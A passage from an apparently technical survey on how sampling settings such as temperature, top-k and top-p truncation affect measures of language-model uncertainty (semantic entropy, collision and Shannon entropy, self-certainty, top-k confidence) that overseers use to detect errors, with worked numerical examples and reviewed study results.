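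Hewitt and colleagues proposed a compromise, eta-sampling, which lowers the fixed threshold when the distribution has high entropy. They also thought it very hard to work out which kinds of text any truncation rule makes impossible, and warned that rare topics and names are especially at risk.

### The same names, split differently

Whether a sampler removes an answer can depend on how the vocabulary splits it into tokens. Suppose a model has to name one of five people, and the sampler keeps the top two tokens at each step. In one vocabulary, each name is a single token. In the other, the first letter is a separate token, so the model chooses a letter and then the rest of the name.

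| Name | Full distribution | Top 2, whole names | Top 2, first letter separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Beth | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Carl | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cora | 0.18 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Chance that two answers agree | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Anna is the most likely name. When each name is a single token, the sampler picks Anna more than half the time. When names are spelled one letter at a time, the first letter is B with probability 0.39 and C with probability 0.37, because each combines the probabilities of two names. A has only 0.24, so the sampler removes it and Anna never appears. Two answers are twice as likely to agree with whole-name tokens as with separate letters, even though the model assigns the names the same probabilities in both cases.

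Sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 avoids the problem, since the probabilities of the letter and the rest of the name multiply to the same total however the name is split. The problem returns at low temperatures, even without truncation. At T = 0.5, Anna's share is 0.28 if names are sampled whole and 0.17 if the letter is sampled separately. Differences in agreement between two models can therefore come partly from their vocabularies.

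### What settings have researchers used?

Much of the evidence for agreement-based methods comes from truncated samples. Wang and colleagues truncated the samples from three of their four models, and Farquhar and colleagues used both top-p and top-k. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of clinical questions, used settings meant to match typical use.

| Study | Temperature | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.5 or 0.7 | top-k 40, none for GPT-3 |
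| Kuhn and colleagues | 0.5 | none stated |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 1.0 | top-p 0.9 and top-k 50 |
| *Mind the Gap* | 0.6 | top-p 0.9 |

Kuhn and colleagues, who proposed semantic entropy, left top-p and top-k sampling to future work. But they generated their answers with Hugging Face's library, which has long kept only the 50 most likely tokens by default, so their samples may have been truncated anyway.

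Farquhar and colleagues did not find semantic entropy "particularly sensitive to details of the sampling scheme". Two other papers also report mostly small effects. *Mind the Gap* found that raising the temperature to 1.0 had little effect on how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones, or on its calibration, except that DeepSeek-R1-70B became less accurate and less well calibrated. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) compared temperature sampling with top-p sampling on Llama 2-7B-Chat, scoring how much rejecting the most uncertain answers improves the quality of the rest. The two methods averaged 30.8 and 31.0 on one set of comparisons, and 22.5 and 23.2 on the other.

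These results suggest that monitors can still find ordinary errors by comparing truncated samples. When a model is unsure of an answer, the alternatives are usually probable enough to remain after truncation. The results are weak evidence about rare behaviours, which hardly affect an average over hundreds of questions.

Some sharpening of the distribution is useful. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at T = 0.5. At T = 1.5, many answers were meaningless combinations of words from the question's source text, and the accuracy of the grouping step fell from over 92% to 61%. Disagreement among such answers reflects their incoherence more than the model's uncertainty.

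### Fitting the temperature

An overseer can fit the sampling temperature instead of choosing it by convention. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) did this for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions with known answers, in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. The fitted temperature has to be applied during sampling because the confidence is computed from the samples, whereas a correction to token probabilities can be made outside the sampler.

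The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B when confidence is the share of ten sampled answers in each group. The model produced the answers being judged by always choosing the most likely token, so they were the same at every temperature.

| Questions | T = 1.0 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
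| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

The fitted temperature also improved calibration on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the fixed settings were poorly calibrated. But T = 0.5 was slightly better for ranking on Natural Questions with two of the four ways of computing confidence.

Lamb and colleagues present T = 1.0 as the setting that Farquhar and colleagues used. But Farquhar and colleagues also applied top-p and top-k, which sharpen the distribution much as a lower temperature does, so the weak results at T = 1.0 may not apply to their method.

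### Does turning truncation off ruin the answers?

An overseer who wants to find rare behaviours could sample without truncation, but only if the model still produces usable text. La Rosa tested this in September 2026 on 13 open models, using 50 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro as temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10.

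In the six fragile models, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models did not give more wrong answers. A monitor that counts these responses as disagreement would treat broken text as uncertainty. Counting them separately also lets an overseer identify a fragile model without knowing the right answers. Post-training matters too, since Hermes-3 lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38, although both are built on the same base model.

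At T = 1.3, every truncation rule improved the fragile models' accuracy, and the best rule for each model brought its accuracy to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. At 0.7 and 1.0, truncation gave no clear benefit to the six robust models on which La Rosa compared the rules. The largest gain was 3.3 points, though with so few questions the true gain could be as large as 9. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. Its accuracy was already 8 points lower at T = 1.0, and two of the rules raised it by about 11 points.

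For most of these models, then, an overseer could turn truncation off at T = 1 without losing much accuracy. Turning it off might do more harm in longer or more open-ended text. The models La Rosa tested had at most 12 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning mode, and the study did not measure how varied their answers were.

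## Which measures of uncertainty survive truncation?

An overseer who sees token probabilities can measure uncertainty better than one who sees only sampled answers, because truncation leaves some measures unchanged and limits others to a known range. In the table of common measures, "unchanged" means that the overseer can still compute the original value exactly, "boundable" means that the visible numbers confine it to a usable range, and "lost" means that they don't. The first two columns describe a top-k list recorded at T = 1. The last column is for an overseer who sees the whole distribution but doesn't know the temperature applied to it.

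| Measure | Raw top-k list | Rescaled top-k list | Unknown temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, order of kept tokens | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Log-odds between kept tokens | unchanged | unchanged | divided by T |
| Top probability, margin | unchanged | lost | lost |
| Tail mass | unchanged | lost | lost |
| Average log-probability of an answer | unchanged if the list covers every chosen token | lost | lost |
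| Average of the top-k log-probabilities | unchanged | lost | lost |
| Collision entropy | boundable, narrowly | lost | lost |
| Shannon entropy | boundable | lost | lost |
| Self-certainty | lower limit only | lost | lost |
| Total size of the logits | lost | lost | lost |

If the overseer knows T, they can recover every row except the last from the whole distribution, but only the first two rows exactly from a truncated list.

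The measures in those two rows survive truncation because they ignore everything outside the list, so they don't reflect how much probability lies there. In the main example, one token has a probability of 0.30, nineteen share 0.30 and 10,000 share 0.40. The log-odds of the first token against the second are 2.94, the same as for a model choosing between two words with probabilities of 95% and 5%. An overseer should therefore read log-odds together with the tail mass. Judge scores, which depend only on log-odds, and ranks in a lens readout should also be read this way.

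The top probability and the margin can be read from the raw list, and the tail mass is 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which tries to predict whether generated code works, uses the margin averaged over all tokens of a response. Raw lists give this average exactly. After rescaling, no single correction restores it, because ε differs from token to token.

### Collision entropy

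Collision entropy is another name for the Rényi entropy of order 2, −ln Σ pᵢ². Squaring makes small probabilities much smaller, so the tail hardly matters, and a raw list limits how much it can matter:

1. No tail token is likelier than the least likely kept token, whose probability we can call p_k.
2. The square of a tail token's probability is therefore at most p_k times that probability.
3. Adding these up, the squares in the tail come to at most ε p_k.

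In the main example, the squares of the twenty kept probabilities add up to 0.0947. The tail adds at most 0.40 × 0.0158 = 0.0063, so the full sum lies between 0.0947 and 0.1011. An overseer who cannot see 40% of the distribution can therefore place collision entropy between 2.29 and 2.36 nats, a range of 0.07 nats. The true value is just under 2.36.

Rescaling the list loses this accuracy. It divides the sum of squares by (1 − ε)², which raises the sum to 0.263 and lowers the reported entropy to 1.34 nats, far outside the interval. Treating the whole tail as one extra token is almost as bad, because it adds 0.40² = 0.16 to the sum and gives 1.37 nats. The right approach is to leave the kept probabilities unscaled and add between 0 and ε p_k to their sum of squares.

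Higher orders give even narrower intervals. At order 3, the raw list puts the Rényi entropy between 1.803 and 1.805 nats, and at infinite order it gives the exact value. However, these measures reveal very little about the tail. An overseer looking for rare behaviour couldn't tell from the collision entropy whether the missing 0.40 is spread over thirty tokens or thirty thousand.

### Three ways to estimate Shannon entropy

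Shannon entropy gives rare tokens more weight, so the way an analyst handles the missing probability matters more. Researchers commonly do one of three things:

- Drop the tail and add up the terms −p ln p for the listed tokens only, as Moslonka and colleagues do.
- Put the tail in one bucket, as if it were a single token with probability ε. Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, does this to find errors in GPT-4o's transcriptions of scanned mathematics.
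- Rescale the list, as Shapiro and colleagues do.

The next table applies all three to distributions over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In the light-tailed distribution, the top token has probability 0.95, nineteen others share 0.049 and 10,000 share 0.001. In the flat distribution, every token has the same probability. The last three rows give the true entropy and the range the raw list allows.

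| Entropy in nats | Light tail | Main example | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail dropped | 0.34 | 1.61 | 0.002 |
| One bucket for the tail | 0.35 | 1.97 | 0.003 |
| Rescaled | 0.34 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| Lowest value the list allows | 0.35 | 3.27 | 11.51 |
| True value | 0.36 | 5.66 | 11.51 |
| Highest value the list allows | 0.36 | 6.58 | 11.51 |

With a light tail, the choice of estimate hardly matters. In the main example, all three estimates are less than half the true value, and the best is still 1.1 nats below the lowest value consistent with the list. For the flat distribution, dropping the tail or putting it in one bucket gives almost zero, which indicates complete certainty, although the model is as uncertain as it can be. Such distributions are rare in a language model's output but can occur in lens readouts.

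The one-bucket estimate can't be too high, as Kaltchenko also proves. By the entropy identity, it is too low by exactly ε times the entropy of the tail. Kaltchenko's program requests a longer list next time if the bucket holds more than 0.1 of the probability. Just below that limit, the estimate could still be about 1.15 nats too low if the tail were spread evenly over 100,000 tokens.

*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) adds the same bucket, calls it "other", and describes the result as "likely a slight underestimate". That description is fair for a light tail, but in the main example the estimate is about a third of the true value.

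Some scores exclude a token before rescaling, which increases the tail's share of the remaining probability. One input to the detector that Shapiro and colleagues trained is the entropy of the alternatives, which leaves out the token the model generated and rescales the other nineteen. Removing the top token raises the tail's share from 0.1% to 2% in the light-tailed distribution and from 40% to 57% in the main example. A list that is complete enough for ordinary entropy may therefore not be complete enough for this score.

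A biased estimate can still rank answers well. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) approximates entropy from the top K probabilities, choosing K adaptively and deliberately filtering out low probabilities. On three sets of free-form questions, it reports better results than methods that require more computation.

### How to build the interval

The range in the last rows of the table is calculated the same way as the earlier one for a vocabulary of 150,000. In the main example, the listed tokens contribute a fixed 1.61 nats. The tail adds at most 4.97 nats, if the missing probability is spread evenly over the 99,980 unlisted tokens, and at least 1.67 nats, if it is concentrated on as few tokens as the ranking permits.

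The distributions at both extremes would have produced the same list, so narrowing the interval requires more information. If the missing probability is smaller than p_k, a single token could hold all of it, and the lowest value is the one-bucket estimate.

The width of the interval is at most

ε ln((|V| − k) p_k / ε)

where |V| is the vocabulary size and k the number of listed tokens. The missing probability matters most. The vocabulary enters only through a logarithm, so an overseer who underestimates it by a factor of two makes the upper end only 0.28 nats too low in the main example. If the twentieth token has a twentieth as much probability as the whole tail, the width is about 8.5ε. At the lowest and highest average losses researchers have measured for lists of twenty, 0.02% and 5%, that is about 0.002 and 0.43 nats.

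The list of twenty probabilities narrows the possible range of entropy much more than the top probability alone. *ACPO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, derives lower and upper limits on entropy from the top probability and the vocabulary size. For a top probability of 0.30 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limits are 1.20 and 8.67 nats. Using the other nineteen probabilities in the list cuts that range by more than half.

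Intervals can also prevent the earlier reversal, in which rescaling made the heavy-tailed position seem more certain than one with no tail. The position with no tail has an entropy of exactly 2.44 nats, since its list is complete, and the heavy-tailed one has at least 3.27. These intervals don't overlap, so the overseer knows the heavy-tailed position is less certain without knowing its exact entropy. If they did overlap, the overseer couldn't tell from them which position was less certain.

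### Self-certainty needs the whole vocabulary

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced a score that gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight:

self-certainty = −(1/|V|) Σ ln(|V| pⱼ)

Self-certainty is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, averaged over all the tokens of a response. It is zero for a flat distribution and grows as most of the vocabulary becomes less likely. The score includes the logarithm of every vocabulary token's probability, so it becomes infinite if even one of those probabilities is zero. Any truncation that sets the discarded tokens' probabilities to zero therefore makes the score unusable.

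A raw list doesn't help much either. The score is lowest when the missing probability is spread evenly over the tail tokens, which gives 0.91 for the list in the main example if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The score has no upper limit, because a tail token's probability could be arbitrarily close to zero.

Self-certainty depends almost entirely on tokens the model will never write. Suppose two models give the same probabilities to the same top twenty tokens, leaving a total probability of 0.001 for the other 99,980. One model spreads this evenly. The other puts nearly all of it on 100 tokens and gives each of the rest 10⁻¹². Their entropies differ by only 0.007 nats, but self-certainty is 6.9 for the first model and 16.1 for the second.

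Despite this, self-certainty did well in Kang and colleagues' tests. They generated 64 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and picked the response with the highest score. Self-certainty was the only measure whose accuracy kept improving up to 64 responses. Entropy, perplexity and the sum of squared probabilities levelled off or declined after 16. The sum of squared probabilities did worse than self-certainty even though truncation barely affects the sum and makes self-certainty unusable.

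On the MATH problems, though, picking the most self-certain of 64 responses was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a simple majority vote. Kang and colleagues also combined the two methods. They ranked the N responses by self-certainty and gave the response at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p, where a larger p favours the top ranks more. With p = 1.2, this was right 64.1% of the time, slightly better than majority voting alone.

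*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) also finds only a small advantage for self-certainty. Its average correlation with accuracy was 0.605, compared with 0.571 for negative entropy and 0.594 for preferring shorter responses. An overseer who sees only a top-k list probably loses little by using another score, though neither study compares self-certainty with a truncated measure.

### What softmax removes

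Some scores use the size of the logits rather than the differences between them, on the idea that large logits might reflect more evidence than small ones with the same differences. One is the energy score, built on ln Σ exp(zⱼ). Another is Logit-induced Token Uncertainty, which Moslonka and colleagues mention among methods that need only a single response.

These scores cannot be computed from probabilities alone, even those for the whole vocabulary. Logits of 12 and 10 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0. The energy term is 12.1 for the first pair and 2.1 for the second, but softmax removes the difference. An overseer who runs an open model can save the logits instead, and vLLM has a setting for this.

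The overall level of the logits may not mean anything. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the log loss used in training unchanged, so the loss doesn't directly push the level towards any value. If the level does track the model's knowledge, that is a side effect of training, and an overseer would have to check it separately for each model.

### The average over the top k

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a score that an overseer can compute from an ordinary list:

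C = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ, summed over the k likeliest tokens

A high average negative log-probability over the listed tokens counts as confident, even though a token's negative log-probability is large when that token is unlikely. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains that when one token has nearly all the probability, the other listed tokens have tiny probabilities, and their large negative log-probabilities dominate the average.

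Fu and colleagues call the average of C over a response "self-certainty", as does *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which uses the top twenty tokens. The formula resembles Kang and colleagues' formula, but it is a different measure because it averages over twenty tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. In the example with two kinds of tail, C is identical for both models.

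The top-k average doesn't show whether the listed tokens are unlikely because the first one dominates or because the probability is spread too thinly for any token to have much. The table compares four distributions. In the nearly certain one, the top token has a probability of 0.9905 and the other nineteen have 0.0005 each.

| Distribution | Entropy | Top-20 average C | C after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
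| Nearly certain | 0.08 | 7.22 | 7.22 |
| Twenty equally likely tokens | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Main example | 5.66 | 4.00 | 3.49 |
| Flat over 100,000 tokens | 11.51 | 11.51 | 3.00 |

By this score, the model is most confident when its distribution is flat. Rescaling subtracts −ln(1 − ε) from C, which makes the model look less confident, whereas it makes the top probability and entropy show more confidence. Rescaling corrects the flat case, but the rescaled score still ranks the main example as more confident than a choice among twenty equally likely tokens.

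*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) limits its claim that higher scores indicate a peaked distribution to "the regime targeted by DeepConf". A reasoning model's output distribution usually has light tails, so the score's flaw should rarely matter there. But an overseer who applied the score to early-layer lens readouts could easily mistake noise for certainty.

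That study uses k = 5 instead of 20 to save storage, and scales the score with a constant of 8, chosen from the range in preliminary experiments. The scale also depends on k. In the nearly certain case, C is 7.22 with twenty tokens and 6.08 with five, so a threshold set for one value of k doesn't work for the other.

Fu and colleagues generate hundreds of solutions to the same problem, keep those with the highest confidence scores and take a vote weighted by score. The method only compares scores within a problem, so they don't have to be calibrated and mostly don't need a fixed scale. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, keeping the top 10% by confidence near the end of each solution raised accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9%, a gain of about one problem.

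The results vary between models. On another competition, HMMT 2025, keeping the top 10% by average confidence raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 84.3% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues also scored each solution by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. With the best number of solutions for each setting, keeping the top 10% by this score helped in 12 of 20 combinations of model and test and hurt in the other eight, for an average gain of 1.2 points. They attribute the losses to confident solutions agreeing on a wrong answer, which a complete distribution wouldn't have prevented.

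Scoring a solution by its least confident stretch also doesn't single out a weak part when the solution is short. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* points out that a solution of fewer than 2,048 tokens contains only one stretch, so its score is its average confidence. This was true of 44% of the answered MATH problems in the paper's data and 75% of the answered GSM8K problems.

### Entropy divided by log k

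Entropy's maximum depends on the length of the list, so some researchers divide entropy by its maximum to get a number between 0 and 1. *HE-SNR* (2026), a study of how to train models for software tasks, proves that the maximum for a rescaled list of k tokens is ln k. *Functional Entropy* turns top-k entropy into a confidence score by normalizing it this way. *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio itself as an uncertainty score.

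The score covers only the top twenty tokens, though its fixed maximum makes it look complete. In the main example, dividing the rescaled entropy of 2.17 nats by the maximum, ln 20 = 3.00, gives an uncertainty of 0.72. The true entropy is 5.66 nats, almost twice that maximum. Any distribution that is flat over its top twenty tokens gets a score of 1, whether the model is choosing among twenty tokens or 100,000.

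The same ceiling complicates a result in *HE-SNR*, which plots rescaled top-ten entropies for one model, finds clusters near ln 2 and ln 10, and interprets such clusters as choices among two or ten candidates. The cluster near ln 2 is good evidence of two-way choices, but ln 10 is the maximum entropy for a list of ten, so the cluster there may also include choices among many more tokens.

Song and colleagues use the score to decide which retrieved documents to give a model. They count a document as useful if adding it lowers the model's average uncertainty. In one setting, this raised answer quality by 12–20% while cutting the input by more than three-quarters, so the truncated score is useful. But it can miss a large drop in uncertainty. If a document eliminated the tail in the main example and raised the probabilities of the twenty listed tokens in proportion, the true entropy would fall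 from 5.66 to 2.17 nats, but the score would stay at 0.72 and the document would appear useless.

Dividing the entropy H by ln k, where k is the number of options, also doesn't turn it into a probability of being right. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested this on Laya, a small model that reads a text and chooses from a user-supplied list of options. Laya returns two confidence numbers for each choice, the top probability and 1 − H/ln k. Nothing is truncated, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the formula.

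| On 1,040 questions | Top probability | Entropy field |
|---|---|---|
| Average (accuracy was 0.688) | 0.718 | 0.469 |
| ECE | 0.072 | 0.307 |
| Area under risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.187 | 0.197 |

The last row measures how well each field ranks answers, by averaging the error rate among the answers an overseer would keep across different cut-offs. The two fields rank answers almost equally well, so either would work for an overseer who can review only a fixed number of answers. But an overseer who read the entropy field as the probability that an answer is right would be far off. The questions were synthetic and another language model supplied the labels, so the exact figures may not carry over to real use.

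The relation between the two fields also depends on the number of options. If the top option has a probability of 0.70 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy field is 0.25 with three options and 0.46 with twelve. The difference is much larger in Laya's results, where the field averaged 0.30 on questions with three to five options and 0.94 on questions with twelve. Accuracy was only slightly higher on the twelve-option questions.

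Temperature probably explains much of that jump. Laya divides its logits by a stored temperature that depends on the number of options. The temperature is 1.76 for three to five options, which flattens the distribution, and effectively 0.5 for twelve, which sharpens it. The top probability rose too, from 0.63 to 0.95.

These opposite adjustments also make the ECE of 0.072 for the top probability look better than it should. Laya was underconfident by about 0.05 on the shorter lists and overconfident by 0.22 on the longer ones, so the errors partly cancelled. Over all 1,065 questions, the pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average of the ECEs for each question type was 0.143. Khan and Misri got most of the practical benefit of recalibration just by setting a separate threshold for each type. With a target error rate of 10%, replacing a single threshold with separate ones raised the share of questions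 Laya could answer from 6.9% to 45.4%.

### Reporting every compatible distribution

The intervals for entropy apply a more general idea of reporting every result the missing probability allows instead of choosing one way to fill it in. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) proposes this for systems that use a language model's probabilities to estimate something about the world, such as whether a patient needs urgent care.

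Suppose there are four possible states, and the interface returns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 for the first two. The other two share the missing 0.20, but the overseer doesn't know how. Dixon's answer is the set of all distributions of the form

(0.55, 0.25, a, 0.20 − a), with a anywhere from 0 to 0.20

The set includes every way of splitting the missing 0.20, so it doesn't assume an equal split or leave the total at 0.80 by setting the missing states to zero. Dixon measures the set's size as the largest difference between any two of its members, summing the absolute differences over all four states. Here that is 0.40, between the members with a = 0 and a = 0.20. In general, the size is at most twice the missing probability. If only one state were missing, its probability would have to be 0.20 and the set would contain a single distribution.

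Dixon's set doesn't use the ranking, but when the interface returns the likeliest states, using it can make the set much smaller. Suppose the top two states had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, leaving 0.40 for the two missing states. Without the ranking, a could range from 0 to 0.40, and the set's size would be 0.80. With the ranking, neither missing state can have more than 0.25, so a must lie between 0.15 and 0.25, and the size drops to 0.20.

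In simulations with four states and only the top two reported, the set contained the true distribution in all 400 trials at each setting. This follows from how the set is built, and as Dixon points out, an enormous set would also always contain the truth. The set's size is therefore more informative. Its average ranged from 0.14 when little probability was missing to 0.70 when much was.

The drawback is that a set may not determine the decision. In the example with 0.55 and 0.25, a rule that acts when the first state's probability exceeds 0.50 still works, because that probability is exact. A rule that raises an alarm when the third state's probability exceeds 0.10 can't be applied, because a could be above or below 0.10. Similarly, the entropy interval of 3.27 to 6.58 nats is enough to flag the main example if the threshold is 3, but not if it is 5.

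Dixon suggests sending unresolved cases to a person or declining to answer. The workload depends on how often probability is missing near a threshold. It should be small for multiple-choice answers and code, where lists are nearly complete. Many more cases could be unresolved in creative writing, where truncation can remove more than 1% of the probability for one token in five. An overseer might do better there to request a longer list or switch to collision entropy.

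The method requires the amount of probability missing from the states themselves, which a list of tokens doesn't always show. In free text, a state such as "urgent" might correspond to thousands of phrases, and the probabilities of most of them never appear in any list. Dixon's tests with real models avoided this problem by making GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini answer with a single code. The lists then covered at least 99.99998% of the probability, so only the simulations tested the sets.

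Those tests also show that a model's probabilities can be wrong even when the list is complete. In one case about financial markets, GPT-4.1 mini gave 0.35 to a favourable market and 0.65 to a weakening one, with almost no probability missing from the list. Dixon had calculated the correct probabilities, 0.993 and 0.007, from the rules that generated the case. The set of distributions compatible with the list was practically a single point, far from the correct distribution. Fitting a correction on other cases reduced the average error by more than three-quarters for both models.
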